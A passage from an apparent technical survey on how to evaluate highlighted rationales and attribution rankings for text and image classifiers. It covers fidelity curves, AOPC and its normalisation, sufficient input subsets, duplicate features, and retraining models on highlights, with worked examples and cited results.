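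### Adding words to a highlight

An experimenter can add irrelevant words to a highlight, rather than look for ones already there, and see whether the score changes. Carton and colleagues did this in their 2021 study of BERT's accuracy on MultiRC's human rationales. They tried adding random tokens from outside the highlight, dropping random highlighted tokens, and swapping highlighted tokens for unhighlighted ones.

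The average rationale had 52 tokens, so a corruption rate of 40% means dropping about 21 tokens, adding about 21, or both. Dropping 40% eliminated the rationales' six-point accuracy advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of tokens did far less harm. Carton and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is a more serious error than extra words when a model learns from rationales.

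The difference was also clear among the rationales from which BERT had originally predicted the correct label:

| Dataset | Share dropped before accuracy fell below the full-text level | Effect of adding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | About 50% | Far less harmful than dropping |
| FEVER | About 10% | Accuracy stayed above the full-text level |
| E-SNLI | About 3% | Accuracy levelled off |

E-SNLI rationales average only six tokens, so a 3% rate amounts to one dropped token in every five or six texts.

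These results show that a model's accuracy on a highlight is a poor measure of padding. An annotator could add many unnecessary words to a MultiRC rationale without changing BERT's accuracy much. However, the added tokens were random, and some may have contained evidence. People who highlight too much usually include whole phrases or sentences, which could affect a model differently.

The results also depended on how the model was trained. Carton and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of BERT trained on both full texts and human rationales. Dropping tokens still did more harm than adding them in MultiRC and FEVER, but adding them did more harm in E-SNLI. Label leakage could explain the E-SNLI result, because extra words would obscure any clue to the label in the pattern of highlighting.

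## Removing tokens in order of importance

A fidelity curve drops highlighted words at random because a mask of ones and zeros doesn't rank them. Attribution methods give each token an importance score, so an experimenter can remove tokens in the order of their scores to produce an ordered removal curve. This can group the useless tokens together, producing a stretch of the curve where the output stays flat, whereas random removal mixes them with useful tokens at every step.

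The order in which tokens are removed depends on the attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. The paper traces many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing feature. A fidelity curve made by removing tokens in order of importance therefore tests both the scores and the model, and either can cause an odd shape.

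### Deletion, insertion and their areas

*RISE* (2018) proposed two curves for judging heat maps of images. A deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as parts of the full input are removed, starting with the most important. A good ranking makes the probability drop sharply, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the most important parts first. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is better.

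In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues also removed parts in the opposite order, least relevant first. With a good ranking, the output curve then stays flat until only the important parts remain. The area between this curve and the most-relevant-first curve gives a single score for the ranking.

Removing the least relevant tokens first produces the same inputs as insertion, in reverse order. For example, removing seven of ten tokens leaves the top three, which are also the first three that insertion adds. The two curves match only if the experimenter fills the gaps in the same way in both tests, but image researchers often use black pixels for deletion and blurred ones for insertion.

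Deletion and insertion can rank explanations differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary one, such as a black square. Insertion also gives better scores to heat maps that spread importance widely, because they add secondary evidence early, while deletion gives better scores to sharper ones. But deletion ends at an empty input, where a model's response may be arbitrary.

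For text, the usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For N tokens in a given order, it is the average drop in the model's output:

> AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for k = 1 to N, of [p(full) − p(text without the first k tokens)]

Removing the most important tokens first makes AOPC a measure of comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Removing the least important tokens first makes it a measure of sufficiency, where lower is better, as in ERASER.

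### A flat stretch of nine words

An example is the ten-word review "We watched this dull, tedious, boring film on Tuesday evening." Two invented classifiers both give "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the whole sentence and 0.5 for an empty text. The first gives 0.9 as long as any one of the three adjectives is present, while the second responds only to "tedious". An attribution method ranks "tedious" first, "dull" second and "boring" third, followed by the other seven words.

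| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first, either classifier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Most important first, any adjective is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Most important first, only "tedious" counts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Removing the least important words first gives the same curve for both classifiers, which is flat for nine words. For the first classifier, seven of these words are irrelevant and two are redundant, while for the second all nine are irrelevant. The curve is flat for both kinds of word because "tedious" stays in the text until the last step, and while it is there, removing "dull" has no more effect than removing an irrelevant word like "Tuesday".

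To separate them, the experimenter goes back to the full sentence and removes "tedious", the word whose loss ended the flat stretch. The second classifier's probability falls to 0.5, so none of the other nine words can substitute for "tedious", but the first classifier's stays at 0.9, so at least one of them can. For the first classifier, the experimenter then removes the remaining words from least to most important, and the probability falls when "dull" is removed. Another round that starts without "tedious" and "dull" identifies "boring" in the same way. With all three adjectives removed, the probability is 0.5 from the start.

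A slow drop in most-important-first order is weaker evidence of redundancy, because a bad ranking also causes a slow drop. If the method had ranked "tedious" last for the second classifier, the deletion curve would have stayed at 0.9 through nine removals. Redundancy can also make the ranking bad. Under the first classifier, a method that scores each word by removing only that word gives every word a score of zero, so the order is arbitrary.

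### What normalising the area hides

The first classifier's AOPC of 0.32 is lower than the second's 0.40, although no ranking could do better for either. *Normalized AOPC* corrects for this by finding the lowest and highest values that any order of the tokens can produce:

> normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

In the example, the limits are 0.04 and 0.32 for the first classifier and 0.04 and 0.40 for the second. The ranking gets a normalised score of 1 for both classifiers in most-important-first order. Normalising is fair to the attribution method, but it removes the difference that revealed the duplicates.

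*Normalized AOPC* uses two small models to show how strongly redundancy and dependency affect the limits. Each model has four features and outputs 1 when all are present. In the redundant model, either of the first two features is enough to contribute 0.7, and either of the last two is enough to contribute 0.3. In the dependent model, both features of a pair must be present for the pair to make its contribution.

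| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| Dependent | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The dependent model's worst possible ranking scores higher on comprehensiveness than the redundant model's best possible ranking. Comparing raw AOPC between models can therefore make redundancy look like a bad explanation, and *Normalized AOPC* counts eleven studies at leading venues that made such comparisons. Experimenters looking for redundancy should report the limits alongside the normalised score, because a low upper limit suggests redundancy.

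Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, so they were calculated only for texts of at most twelve words. For longer texts, a beam search builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five was enough on most of the datasets, but a set of news articles required keeping 1,000.

### When one ranking gives the best subset at every size

A ranking of tokens also gives a highlight of any length, such as the top three tokens or the top ten. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) examines when the ranking with the largest area under its insertion curve also gives the best highlight at every length.

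Let the best subset of size n be the n features that best preserve the model's output. A single ranking can reach the maximum at every size only if these subsets are nested, meaning that each contains the best subset of the size below, because the top n features of a ranking always include its top n − 1. If the subsets are nested, a ranking that adds their features one by one reaches the maximum at every size. This ranking also has the largest area, because the area is an average with one term for each size and no ranking can exceed the best subset's value at any size.

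Dependency between tokens easily breaks the condition. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" 0.5 for an empty text, adds 0.15 for "cheap", and adds 0.2 if "not" and "funny" occur together. Redundancy can also break it. Suppose that in another review "wooden" (about the acting) and "predictable" (about the plot) each add 0.16, and that "disappointing" hints at both faults. "Disappointing" adds 0.2 alone, brings the total increase to 0.26 with either of the other words, and adds nothing when both are present.

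| Size | Best subset, dependent case | Probability | Best subset, redundant case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap | 0.65 | disappointing | 0.70 |
| 2 | not, funny | 0.70 | wooden, predictable | 0.82 |
| 3 | all three | 0.85 | all three | 0.82 |

In both cases, the best pair doesn't include the best single word. In the dependent case, "cheap, not, funny" has the largest insertion area, averaging 0.717 over the three sizes compared with 0.683 for "not, funny, cheap", but its first two words aren't the best pair. In the redundant case, "wooden, predictable, disappointing" has the largest area, 0.767 compared with 0.760 for the best order that starts with "disappointing", but its first word isn't the best single word.

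Møller and colleagues call the condition monotonicity and concede it is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. The name can mislead, because the subsets in both examples aren't nested even though adding a word never lowers the probability. They also argue that anyone who shows a single heat map of relative importance implicitly assumes the condition, since otherwise each highlight length would need its own map. This is a good reason to search again for each length when words are likely to depend on or duplicate one another.

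Optimising the area can still be useful when the condition fails. Møller and colleagues trained a second network to rank an image's pixels so that the top-ranked ones preserve the classifier's output, with the number of pixels kept chosen at random. In tests on four image classifiers with 1,000 images, the network's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for the method from *RISE*, although the network came fifth on one classifier.

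The new method's advantage is unsurprising on a score that it optimises, but it also did well on a different test. On one classifier, removing 16.8% of the image in the new method's order changed the predicted class, compared with 24.2% in the other method's order. The areas depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On another classifier, the new method scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blurring, but it stayed ahead of the two methods it was compared with.

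### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, avoid relying on a fixed ranking. They look for sufficient input subsets, small sets of tokens that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold when the experimenter masks everything else. The search has three steps:

1. Start with the full text. Try masking each remaining token in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the output highest. Continue until nothing remains, and record the order.
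2. Starting from an empty text, restore tokens in reverse order, the last one masked first, until the output reaches the threshold. These tokens form the first sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset and repeat the search on the remaining tokens. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold together.

The first step updates the order after every removal. Once "dull" and "boring" are removed, "tedious" becomes essential, so the search keeps it. For the ten-word review, the first pass takes 55 runs of the model (10 + 9 + … + 1). The pass has to continue to the end because the output can dip below the threshold and then recover. Carter and colleagues show a handwritten 9 for which stopping at the first dip would have produced a much larger subset.

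With a threshold of 0.8, the first classifier from the ten-word example yields three subsets, "tedious", "dull" and "boring", and seven leftover words. The second yields only "tedious" and nine leftovers. Repeated extraction separates the duplicates, which the flat stretch did not reveal. Carter and colleagues prove that, for simple functions, the search returns each of several separate groups if any one of them is enough, returns one combined subset if all of them are required, and never returns features that the model does not use.

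The words left over aren't always irrelevant. In the thirteen-word review, the evidence comes in four parts that add 0.1 each: either "dull" or "tedious", "clumsy", "cheap", and the pair "not" and "funny". A subset needs two of these parts to reach a threshold of 0.7. The search may return "clumsy, cheap" and "tedious, not, funny", leaving "dull" among the irrelevant words because "dull" alone reaches only 0.6. If the search breaks ties differently, it can return "dull, clumsy" and "tedious, cheap" and leave "not" and "funny".

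Lowering the threshold to 0.6 removes this problem, but the search now returns five subsets, including "clumsy" and "cheap" separately, although their evidence adds up. When the search returns several subsets, the model has more evidence than it needs to reach the threshold. The experimenter has to run the model on two subsets together to find out whether they are duplicates. Combining the subsets raises the probability for "clumsy" and "cheap", but not for "dull" and "tedious".

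The subsets also can't share tokens, which keeps their number manageable but can hide alternatives. If a review calls a film "not funny or clever", the search may extract "not" and "funny", and "clever" then looks useless because the "not" it depends on is gone. If an empty text already exceeds the threshold, as with WikiAttack's harmless comments, the search returns no subset.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM that predicts ratings from beer reviews. For aroma, the median sufficient subset contained 3.9% of the text, and most reviews had only one or two subsets. When they instead took words in LIME's order until the output reached the same threshold, the median was 7.2%. The longest LIME highlight covered 84% of a review, compared with 17.3% for their method. They could remove most words without changing the prediction, and the words removed first were generally evidence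 against it.

The human highlights in the same data were less dependable. Annotators had marked whole sentences about aroma, but for many reviews those sentences alone did not preserve the LSTM's output. In one case, the output fell from 0.93 to 0.63. Subsets that were sufficient for the LSTM were usually not sufficient for a second network with similar accuracy, so a word that is redundant for one model may be essential for another.

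### Tiny subsets of images

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same search to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of an image's pixels were enough for a classifier to reach 99% confidence. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, a classifier needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. To reduce computation on ImageNet, the search masked pixels in batches, which can make the subsets larger than necessary.

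Four participants classified 100 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 5% of their pixels and got 19.2% right, when guessing would give 10%. The networks were about as accurate on their own 5% subsets as on full images. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the plate's edge and the table.

The other 95% of the pixels may still be relevant. One network classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but a copy trained from a different random start classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Even for a single network, the choice of pixels can depend partly on details of the search. Carter and colleagues found that one network's subsets clustered along the bottom border because of how the search broke ties, and that the batch version of the search selected different pixels. All these subsets were sufficient, which suggests that images contain many interchangeable sets of evidence.

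Classifiers may also respond unpredictably to images that are 95% blank. To address this objection, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced images and found almost no loss of accuracy. This supports their view that the remaining pixels carry a real signal, although the choice of pixels could itself reveal the class.

### Planting duplicates on purpose

With real data, nobody knows in advance which words a model treats as duplicates. Researchers can instead add a copy of a known feature and check how an explanation changes, as Zhao and colleagues did with artificial time series.

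Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn this idea into a score, one part of what they call the explanation reliability index. They make one input feature an increasingly close copy of another by mixing the original with less and less noise. They then compute the importance scores for the input with both features and discard the copy's score. Finally, they compare the result with the scores for an input in which the two features have been merged. The average distance between the two explanations is the drift:

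> redundancy score = 1 / (1 + drift)

A score of 1 means that the copy made no difference to the explanation. The experiments used ten random starts and 500 random samples. Converting the published drifts gives these approximate scores for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity on the way from a blank input to the real one, and for random numbers:

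| Data | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Movement sensors | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Norwegian electricity demand | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that redundancy is a leading cause of unreliable explanations. But their score partly depends on a convention for dividing credit between copies of a feature. Suppose a feature should get 0.4, and a method gives 0.2 each to the feature and its exact copy. Discarding the copy leaves 0.2, while the merged input gives 0.4, so the method loses points for an even split that many people would consider fair. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect 1, and the method they favour has zero drift by construction.

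They also duplicated one axis of a movement sensor. Integrated Gradients gave the original a score of 0.42 and the copy 0.40, while SHAP gave them 0.33 and 0.31. Random scores were 0.51 and 0.50, so nearly equal scores are not evidence that a method has detected a duplicate.

Sengupta and colleagues added repeated instructions, paraphrases and overlapping passages to prompts. They gave GPT-2, a small and old language model, questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Because they kept only the changes that left the model's output the same, any shift in the importance scores was a fault of the explanation. They compared scores from attention, from removing one part of the prompt at a time, and from their own formula for the information in a part that the rest of the prompt lacks.

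| Measure | Attention | Removing one part | Their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit split between duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Credit split between overlapping passages (lower is better) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement of rankings after the change (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Sengupta and colleagues write that their formula suppresses duplicates best, but attention has the lowest split in the first row. The second row comes from a separate test with 30 cases, in which their formula and simple removal performed identically, so that test gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method. A low split is also ambiguous, because a method can produce one by giving neither copy any importance, which makes both look irrelevant.

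One of their example prompts shows the same difficulty with a part that has no duplicate. Removing one part at a time gave the question 92% of the credit, while their formula gave it almost none. They fault the removal method, because a prompt without its question makes no sense whatever evidence it contains. But the question determines which answer is right, so an explanation that gives it almost no credit has missed a part the model needs.

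## Retraining a model on the highlighted text alone

Fidelity curves and ordered removal curves describe one trained model. An experimenter can find out how useful the highlighted words are to other models by training a new model on those words alone.

### Three combinations of training and testing

In their 2020 study, Carton and colleagues compared three combinations of training and test texts, using RoBERTa:

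| Measure | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text accuracy | Full | Full |
| Unadapted accuracy | Full | Rationales only |
| Retrained accuracy | Rationales only | Rationales only |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model on the full training texts and measure its accuracy on the full test texts.
2. Delete the complement from every test text and run the same model again.
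3. Delete the complement from every training text too. Train a new model from the same starting point with the same settings, and measure its accuracy on the shortened test texts.

Full-text and unadapted accuracy come from the same model, so the comparison needs only two training runs. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, one run took from minutes on SST to about six hours on E-SNLI. All three measures are based on how often the model predicts the true label, whereas sufficiency compares the model's output with its original prediction.

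Suppose a model trained on full texts is 90% accurate on full texts and 78% accurate on highlighted text alone, and a model retrained on highlighted text is 88% accurate on it. The drop from 90% to 78% could come from missing evidence, from the shortened texts being unlike the training data, or both. The rise from 78% to 88% comes from retraining, since the test texts are the same. The remaining 2-point gap is between models that were each tested on the kind of text they were trained on, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain it. It is a fair estimate of how much the unhighlighted text helps a model of this kind.

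The retrained model is also at a disadvantage because it has far fewer words to learn from. Carton and colleagues explain that comparing unadapted with retrained accuracy weighs the benefit of complete training data against the benefit of training data that resemble the test data. They expected full-text accuracy to be the highest of the three because the full-text model has both benefits.

### Incidental and potential fidelity

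Carton and colleagues call how well a rationale works with a model that has never trained on rationales its "incidental" fidelity, and how well it could work once a model has adapted to them its "potential" fidelity. In the E-SNLI example, the highlighted words "sits" and "laying" had almost no incidental fidelity for RoBERTa. Their potential fidelity could still be high if a model can learn from other highlighted pairs that someone who sits is not lying down.

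The two kinds of fidelity suit different users. A company that wants to explain the decisions of a classifier already in use needs incidental fidelity, because studying a new model would reveal little about the old one. Someone building a dataset who wants to know whether annotators marked enough evidence needs potential fidelity.

Retrained accuracy is only an estimate of potential fidelity. A larger network or more training examples might reach higher accuracy on the same highlights, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the new model learns to guess the label from the way people highlight.

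### Results on the six datasets

On four of the six datasets, either unadapted or retrained accuracy was higher than full-text accuracy.

| Dataset | Did either rationale measure beat full text? | Carton and colleagues' verdict on the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Movie | Yes | Strong |
| MultiRC | Yes, even without retraining | Strong |
| FEVER | Yes | Strong |
| E-SNLI | Yes, but only after retraining | Mixed |
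| SST | No | Poor |
| WikiAttack | No | Poor |

Retraining raised accuracy above the unadapted model's in four datasets, and above full-text accuracy in three of these. The improvement was largest in E-SNLI, where the unadapted model had lost a lot of accuracy. WikiAttack is the weakest test, because only 1,049 of its comments have human highlights and the researchers had to split the data differently for this experiment.

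The rationales' four wins out of six don't show that highlights beat full text in general, because the rationales had two chances to win on each dataset. If all three accuracies differed only by chance, one of the two rationale measures would come out on top two thirds of the time, which is four datasets out of six. The count is still evidence against the expectation that full text would win everywhere, and individual results are stronger evidence than the count. The MultiRC result, for example, appeared again with BERT in the 2021 study by Carton, Kanoria and Tan.

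### The same sufficiency with opposite effects

On MultiRC, the human highlights had a raw sufficiency of 0.85, and RoBERTa became more accurate when given only the highlights. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell.

Sufficiency falls whenever the model moves away from its original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, so accuracy can rise even as sufficiency falls. For example, a two-class model that always gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 might classify twelve of sixteen full texts correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Given only the highlights, it switches its prediction for three texts, and the probability of its original prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in each. Sufficiency is 0.2 for those three texts and 1 for the other thirteen, so the average is 0.85. Accuracy rises to 94% if the three original predictions were wrong and falls to 56% if they were right.

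MultiRC left more room for such corrections than SST because BERT made more errors on it. In the 2021 study, BERT classified only 68% of the full MultiRC texts correctly. Its F1 score on SST was about 0.90 in Kamp and colleagues' experiments.

SST's highlights may also have hurt accuracy because they contain only phrases with stronger ratings than their parts. A sentence that balances praise against criticism often has a milder rating than its parts, so its highlight could include both the praise and the criticism without the "but" that shows which one prevails.

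Normalising the scores doesn't resolve the conflict, because MultiRC's highlights had lower normalised sufficiency than SST's but still gave better accuracy. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not judge explanations by output probabilities alone.

### What equal accuracy means

If retrained accuracy equals full-text accuracy, the complement adds nothing this kind of model can use beyond the highlighted text. The complement may be irrelevant to the task, or it may repeat evidence already in the highlight. In the thirteen-word film review, if the highlight contains "dull", then "tedious" in the complement is redundant, even though it is good evidence. Telling these cases apart requires training a model on the complement.

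If a model retrained on the highlighted text alone is as accurate as one trained on the full text, that does not show that the model needs every highlighted word. The accuracies are automatically equal when the highlight covers the whole text, and a shorter highlight can still contain one decisive sentence and four useless ones.

Small test sets make it hard to establish that two accuracies are equal. With 200 test texts and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a difference of 1 point could easily be chance. The two models may also succeed on different texts. If each gets 90% of 1,000 texts right, they could disagree on as many as 200, so it helps to report how many texts only one of the models gets right, along with the two totals.

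A perfect learner with unlimited data could ignore useless words, so removing them would not improve its accuracy. If a model retrained on the highlighted text is more accurate than the full-text model, either the unhighlighted text misled the full-text model or the annotator's choice of words added information that the text alone did not provide. The second explanation is always possible with human rationales, because annotators highlight evidence for the label they have chosen.

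### Shorter highlights and random text

To find out whether a model needs all of the highlighted words, the experimenter can train and test further models on shortened rationales. One way is to keep a random share of the highlighted tokens, with the same share in the training and test texts. This resembles a fidelity curve, except that each model has been trained on texts shortened as much as the ones it is tested on.

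The table shows the expected accuracy for three idealised kinds of highlight, given two equally common classes and a model that is always right when the necessary evidence remains and guesses otherwise.

| Highlight | All tokens kept | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable tokens | 100% | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| One decisive token and any number of irrelevant ones | 100% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
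| Three tokens that the model needs together | 100% | 71% | 56% | 51% |

Random shortening reveals redundancy and dependency, but it has the same blind spot for irrelevant words as the average fidelity curve.

To detect unnecessary words in highlights, the experimenter has to choose which words to remove. For example, they could cut endings such as "I have seen" in "worst movie I have seen" from every highlight and retrain the model. If accuracy doesn't change, the endings are unnecessary as a group. Training another model on the endings alone helps show why. If it does no better than guessing, the endings are probably irrelevant, but if it predicts well, they repeat evidence in the remaining words.

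A control with random text shows how much of the retrained accuracy any short extract would achieve. For each text, the experimenter picks as many unhighlighted tokens as the rationale contains, preferably in passages of similar length, and trains a model on them. Suppose full-text accuracy is 90% and retrained accuracy is 88%. If random extracts give 60%, the highlights contain much better evidence than the rest of the text. If random extracts give 87%, almost any part of the text is enough to do the task well, and the annotators' choice of highlights hardly affects accuracy.

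The 2020 comparison did not include this control, but image researchers had already used one. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues trained some networks on the 10% of pixels that their search selected and others on a random 10%, with a different random selection in each of five runs. The random pixels were significantly less informative than the selected ones for networks already trained on full images. New networks trained on the selected pixels lost only a little accuracy.

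These additional conditions increase the computing time. The experiment needs six models, one each for the full text, the intact rationale, three shorter versions and a random extract. With five random starts each, that becomes thirty models, which would take 180 hours on E-SNLI at six hours per model.

### What adaptation changed for BERT

Carton, Kanoria and Tan repeated the comparison using BERT on three datasets. Unlike the retrained model of 2020, their adapted model learned from both full texts and rationales, so it still benefited from complete training data.

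Unadapted models underestimate the value of rationales and adapted ones may overestimate it, so the researchers expected the real benefit of learning from rationales to lie in between. To obtain that benefit, they trained models with the help of human highlights. The last column shows the best of these models, which received no human highlights at test time and had to predict which words were important.

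| Dataset | Full text | Unadapted, rationales only | Adapted, compared with full text | Expected benefit | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | Much higher | Large | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | Slightly higher | Small | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | Much higher, probably through leakage | Unclear | 90.1% |

The gains were 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on E-SNLI, and all but the E-SNLI gain were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues write that these results match their expectations, and the order of the gains does match. Ranking the datasets by the change in unadapted accuracy alone would have given the same order, with +5.8 points on MultiRC, −0.8 on FEVER and −15.8 on E-SNLI. Ranking them by adapted accuracy would have placed E-SNLI too high.

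Three datasets are too few to establish that either measure predicts gains. The ranking of the datasets also depends on how gains are measured. MultiRC had many more errors to correct, and as a share of the original errors, the improvement was largest on FEVER (13%, compared with 10% on MultiRC and 4% on E-SNLI). The best models were also selected from 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for E-SNLI, so luck may account for some of the gains.

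More seriously, none of the three best models used only the highlighted text. They marked the words they predicted to be important but kept the rest in the input. The simplest model that learned to imitate human highlights and hid everything else did worse than ordinary BERT on MultiRC (67.0%) and E-SNLI (87.8%), and slightly better on FEVER (90.7%). The best models' gains show that human highlights can help a model learn, but they don't confirm that a model can do without the unhighlighted text.

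Carton and colleagues also tried to teach the model only with useful highlights, ignoring any human rationale from which the model could not predict the right label during training. This had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on FEVER and E-SNLI. Having fewer highlights to train on may explain the failure, but the result was an early sign that a rationale's test score is a poor guide to its value for learning.

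### Sufficiency and learning in four models

Kamp and colleagues examined this link more widely in 2025, using six datasets and four networks of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They trained each network three times per task. The tasks included recognising arguments, hate speech and the names of people or places.

They measured sufficiency in the same direction as ERASER, as the probability of the true label given the full text minus its probability given the rationale. They renamed it "contextual impact" because a high value means the unhighlighted words raise the probability of the true label. If low contextual impact means a rationale is informative, low values should be associated with larger benefits from learning.

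They tested for two such benefits: how well a model could learn to identify the highlighted tokens, and how much its classification improved with attention regularisation. This form of training adds a penalty when the network's attention weights differ from the human highlight. The full text stays in the input, unlike when a model is trained on the rationales alone.

Attention regularisation raised the average F1 score in only six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the network. The clearest improvement was BERT's 14% gain in F1 on arguments about topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Contextual impact did not reliably predict these gains. For BERT, the correlation was negative, as expected (−0.49), but with only six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other networks, the correlations were weak or absent. Contextual impact was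 also unrelated to how well the models identified highlighted tokens.

For individual texts, the relationship was often reversed, and predictions tended to be correct more often when contextual impact was high. On the task where regularisation helped BERT most, the regularised model's accuracy was 62 points higher for the tenth of texts with the highest contextual impact than for the tenth with the lowest. The difference was 15 points on the task where regularisation helped least. This pattern led Kamp and colleagues to treat contextual impact as a measure of the context rather than of the highlight.

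Part of the large difference at the extremes follows from the formula. If removing the context lowers the probability of the true label by more than 0.5, that probability must have been above 0.5 for the full text, so the original prediction was right. If removing the context raises it by more than 0.5, it must have started below 0.5, and in a two-class task the prediction was wrong. Kamp and colleagues found these thresholds for BERT on arguments. The regularised model probably shares many of the original model's predictions, so the large difference is weak evidence about how the context works. The lack of a reliable link between contextual impact and learning doesn't depend on this argument.

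One comparison by Kamp and colleagues is relevant to whether highlights contain unnecessary words. Several people highlighted each text in the hate speech data. Kamp and colleagues built one set of rationales from every word that anyone had marked and another from only the words that everyone had marked. The larger highlights had lower contextual impact in all four networks and mostly led to better learning. Words that some annotators leave out can therefore be useful to a model.

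### Random tokens as a control for training gains

Training with highlights may improve a model for reasons that have little to do with which words people chose. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared attention regularisation using human highlights with attention regularisation using the same number of random tokens, unhighlighted where possible. The random tokens often improved BERT and a related network, DeBERTa, about as much as the human highlights did.

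The researchers suggest that the penalty helps by adding noise. To test this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. Without regularisation, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, and regularisation with either kind of token hindered this.

Human highlights did help when the data contained a strong false clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in film reviews so that exclamation marks went with positive labels and question marks with negative ones. Regularisation with human highlights made the models less sensitive to the punctuation than regularisation with random tokens did. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2025) also questions the usual explanation of why such training works. It found that greater reliance on the words people highlight did not seem to cause the improved performance on unfamiliar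 kinds of text.

These results weaken the case for using training gains to judge sufficiency or retrained accuracy. If random tokens produce the same gain, there is no reason to expect a rationale's score to predict it.

### Filtering highlights in cancer reports

The largest test of sufficiency as a filter is in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (2025). Metzner, Gao and colleagues trained models to identify from a pathology report which of 69 possible sites a cancer began in. Specialists had highlighted evidence for the site in every training report. The highlights averaged about 14 words, or about 4% of a report.

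The researchers added the highlights to the training data as separate short texts. In some runs, they added only highlights that scored above a threshold on Carton and colleagues' clipped version of sufficiency, where higher is better. As a control, they added other full reports instead. The table gives F1 scores for a standard network and for one with an extra attention mechanism. Each score is averaged over all 69 sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

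| Added to 87,252 reports | Standard network | With extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 highlights | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 highlights with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| 80,950 highlights with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| 96,679 other reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

Removing the worst 3% of highlights helped the standard network a little and the other network hardly at all. The stricter filter gave lower scores than the lenient one for both networks, and accuracy barely changed with either. When the researchers added 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common sites, the results were erratic. For kidney cancer, the standard network's F1 score was 0.521 without highlights, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000. Metzner and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is unreliable for selecting highlights and that annotators should spend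 their time labelling more reports if the goal is accuracy.

The strict filter also changed the mix of cancers. It kept 95% of the highlights for breast cancer, the most common site in the training data, but only 70% of those for pancreatic cancer. Sufficiency was generally higher for common sites, which Metzner and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's greater confidence rather than to better highlighting. A fairer test would normalise the scores, set a separate threshold for each site and compare the filter with removing the same number of highlights at random.

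Metzner and colleagues also trained models on the highlights alone, but tested them on full reports. Compared with training on full reports, this lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 80.1% for the standard network and from 90.0% to 78.0% for the network with extra attention. They see this as a sign that the models need a broad range of information from the reports. But a model trained on 14-word extracts may also do badly on reports of about 550 words because it hasn't seen text like that before. Their test set included 2,446 reports with highlights, so they could have separated the two explanations by testing the same models on those highlights alone.

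## Retraining a model after the highlighted text is removed

Training a model on the highlighted text alone shows how much evidence the highlight contains, but not whether the rest of the text repeats it. To test for repetition, the experimenter cuts the highlighted text from every training and test input and trains a new model on the remaining text. If an attribution method has ranked the tokens, the experimenter can remove a growing share from the top of the ranking, train a new model at each step and plot accuracy against the share removed. A human highlight has no ranking, so it gives only one accuracy measurement, with the whole highlight removed.

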